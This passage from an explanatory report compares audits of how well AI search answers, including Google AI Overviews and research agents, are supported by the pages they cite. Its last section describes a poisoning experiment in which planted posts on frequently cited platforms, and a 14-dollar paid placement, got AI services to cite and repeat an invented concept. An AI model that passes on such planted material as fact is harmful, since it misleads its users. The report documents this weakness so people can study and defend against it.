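Two people rechecked 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. But 20 is a small sample of the "clear" claims, which make up most of the total.

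### Pages the audit could not read

The 7.0 percent figure for omissions is probably too high. The program did not collect pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which received 14.2 percent of the citations. If an overview took a claim from a YouTube video, the judge did not have the evidence and so labeled the claim "omitted".

Xu and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the omitted and incorrect claims appeared in overviews that cited at least one such site. They estimate that if those sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent.

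This lower limit is slightly too low by the audit's own rules. A claim that one page contradicts and another supports is rated "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Only the omitted claims could become supported, and removing those leaves about 6.7 percent. The true effect of the missing pages is probably smaller, since the social media pages surely did not support every omitted claim.

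A different problem is that cited pages change, which can inflate the number of both contradictions and omissions. The program often collected a cited page hours or days after Google wrote the overview. By then, a weather page showed new temperatures, and a correct claim no longer matched it. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48.2 percent of claims passed. School closures had a similar effect in the education category. After Xu and colleagues excluded such searches from three other categories, 85.9 to 94.8 percent of claims passed in every category except climate.

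### Credible sources and supported claims

Better sources do not seem to solve the problem. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines several ratings of news sites, compared with 0.611 for all the results on the first page. The first three results, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the sites cited in the overviews. Yet Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support for the claims are largely independent.

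This conclusion comes without a correlation or other figure, so it is hard to know how weak the relationship is. It is still plausible, because a model can misreport a reliable page as easily as an unreliable one. For example, the claim about Artemis II was wrong even though the cited page had the facts.

### Medical questions in September 2026

From 16 to 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested AI Overviews with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for each conversation. The questions averaged 44 words, and 96.4 percent of them produced an overview.

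The usable overviews contained 24,060 statements. Of these, 20.8 percent were factual statements without a citation, and 17.8 percent were headings or conversational text. Another 10.9 percent cited at least one page that the researchers could not read and had no support in the pages they could read. That left 12,175 statements to score. HallOumi, a classifier that compares AI-written text with source documents, classified 47.1 percent of them as supported.

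HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. It accepted 51 of the 67 that people accepted and rejected 30 of the other 33. Agnoli and colleagues used these error rates to correct the result. If $a$ is the share that the classifier accepts, $s_1$ the share of supported statements that it accepts and $s_0$ the share of unsupported statements that it rejects, the corrected share is:

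$$p = \frac{a + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

The corrected estimate is 56.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 45.3 to 68.6. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

Excluding statements with unreadable pages avoids the inflation in the audit by Xu and colleagues but introduces a bias in the opposite direction, because a statement with one unreadable page was kept if another page supported it and dropped if none did. The supported share before the correction was 47.1 percent. Counting all the excluded statements as unsupported would lower it to 38.8 percent, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56.5 percent.

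Overviews cited no sources for 6.4 percent of low-risk questions and 17.6 percent of high-risk ones, such as those about emergencies. Among short questions, uncited overviews were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

GPT-4.1 also graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. For 2,065 overviews, these criteria named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews contained such a claim. The share of supported statements had no measurable relationship with medical accuracy, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations.

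Agnoli and colleagues consider post-rationalization as one explanation, but their data cannot confirm it. The lack of a relationship may also reflect how they measured accuracy, since 89 percent of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which checking citations does not detect. HallOumi's judgments also differed from people's on 19 of the 100 sampled statements, and errors at that rate would weaken any correlation.

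### Why the rates do not form a trend

In a study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that 5.2 percent of claims in the health category were unsupported. Five months later, Agnoli and colleagues found that 52.9 percent of cited medical statements in AI Overviews were unsupported, or 43.3 percent after correction. The difference between these results does not mean that the product became ten times worse.

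The spring figure comes from only 74 overviews on trending health topics. The September questions were long and often complex, and support declined as complexity rose. The statements were also longer than single claims, with about 41 words of overview text for each, so they had more details that could lack support. HallOumi compared a statement with the pages cited for it, while Grok could find support on any page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues mention another evaluation of AI Overviews, by the company Oumi, in which HallOumi found support for 67 percent of statements. The same classifier can therefore give very different rates on different questions.

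Earlier audits differ even more. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four early services, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. SourceCheckup, an automated evaluation from 2025, tested medical references. These results and the two from 2025 in the table below are for systems that newer versions have since replaced.

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Judge | Failure rate |
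|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023 | Mixed user questions | Sentence not fully supported by its citations | People | 48.5% |
| Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025 | Identify a quoted article | Wrong response | People | Over 60% |
| SourceCheckup, 2025 | Medical | Response not fully supported by its sources | Language model | 50–90% |
| BBC/EBU, October 2025 | News | Response with a significant sourcing problem | Journalists | 31% |
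| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Trending searches | Unsupported claim | Grok 4.1 | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 2026 | Long medical questions | Unsupported cited statement | HallOumi | 52.9% |

An error rate can change several times over depending on whether it counts claims or whole responses. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11.0 percent of claims were unsupported, but 58.1 percent of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues compared their claim-level rate with SourceCheckup's range of 50 to 90 percent as if that range were also a share of statements. It is a share of whole responses, so the 58.1 percent is the closer comparison.

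The share of claims that are unsupported cannot be reliably converted into the share of overviews that contain an unsupported claim. An overview has about 13 claims on average. If each had an independent 11 percent chance of being unsupported, 78 percent of overviews would contain at least one such claim. The actual share is lower because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews.

The Tow Center's 1,600 queries (200 excerpts for each of eight services) tested whether a service could identify the article an excerpt came from, which is a different task from supporting an answer. The testers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so the high error rate shows that the services did poorly at a task Google could handle.

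For the BBC/EBU study, broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have produced more false attributions than ordinary questions would. On average, 31 percent of responses had significant sourcing problems, but the rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18 percent.

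The BBC's comparison with the earlier round it published in February 2025 comes closest to showing a trend. The share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent, which suggests some improvement, although the project team had revised its method between rounds. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

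Repeating the same audit would still produce different answers. When Xu and colleagues entered the same search on different days and got an overview both times, the text was the same in only 0.06 percent of cases. On average, only about 16 percent of the addresses cited in either overview appeared in both. Measuring a trend would therefore require many questions, with the same unit and judge each time.

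### Long reports by research agents

Research agents run many searches and write a long report from what they find. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit, tested these agents alongside ordinary AI search. About 23 percent of statements were unsupported in one service's search mode, and 47 percent were unsupported in another's. The figure was 97.5 percent for one research agent, although its reports were long and full of citations. Research modes often sounded less overconfident, but they still produced unsupported statements.

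DeepTRACE also found services citing an irrelevant page when another source supported the statement. An audit that pools all the cited pages, as Xu and colleagues' does, would miss this error if the supporting page was among them.

The 97.5 percent rate comes from a single agent and may partly reflect pages that the audit could not read, so it is a poor estimate for research agents in general. Newer versions have replaced the systems tested. One plausible cause of unsupported statements is that an agent reads too little of each page. In Chaganti's experiment with a small model, longer extracts made the citations more accurate.

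### An invented concept cited within a week

When an answer accurately reports a false page, checking whether the page supports the answer cannot detect the error. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how easily such pages get into answers. Southern (2026) reported on the experiment in October 2026 in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

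The researchers first asked ten services 120 questions in March 2026 to find out which websites each one cites most. They classed four of the services (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) as English-language and the other six as Chinese. The 20 websites cited most by Wenxin, a Chinese service, received 70.8 percent of its citations, compared with 20.5 percent for DeepSeek's top 20. Many of the most cited websites accept posts from the public. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 let a new user register and post with little or moderate difficulty.

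In April, the researchers published 27 articles on nine platforms, chosen because the services often cite them. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on an existing topic and an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers had confirmed were absent from the services' earlier answers. They then questioned all ten services daily for a week.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses citing an article (%) | Responses repeating a planted detail (%) |
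|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |

The percentages cover only the services that cited an article on that topic, from the day each first cited one. Across all 1,004 responses, 17.5 percent cited an article and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail.

All four English-language services cited the invented concept. No other page on the web discussed it, so a search could find only the planted articles. A cautious response would have been to abstain or to warn that the only sources were a few recent posts. Fewer services cited the opinion, perhaps because it had to compete with existing pages. In a further test with ten other invented topics, at least one service cited or repeated the planted material for nine. ThePrint describes an earlier case from 2024, in which several chatbots treated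 an invented eye disease as real within weeks.

A citation does not prove that a service treated the article as true or even used it. Perplexity cited the invented concept in 37.1 percent of its responses after the first citation but never repeated a planted detail. Liu, Hong and colleagues counted citations and planted details but did not measure how often answers presented the concept as real.

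The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept when monitoring ended four days later. A dead link therefore does not prove that a model invented the address.

Where articles were posted affected whether they appeared in answers more than how many were posted. In all five comparisons of matched articles, the one on a frequently cited platform appeared first. On the most successful of the rarely cited platforms, it took 20 posts before one appeared in any service's answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week.

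Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid one of them 14 dollars to promote an invented medical imaging technique. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its planted terms.
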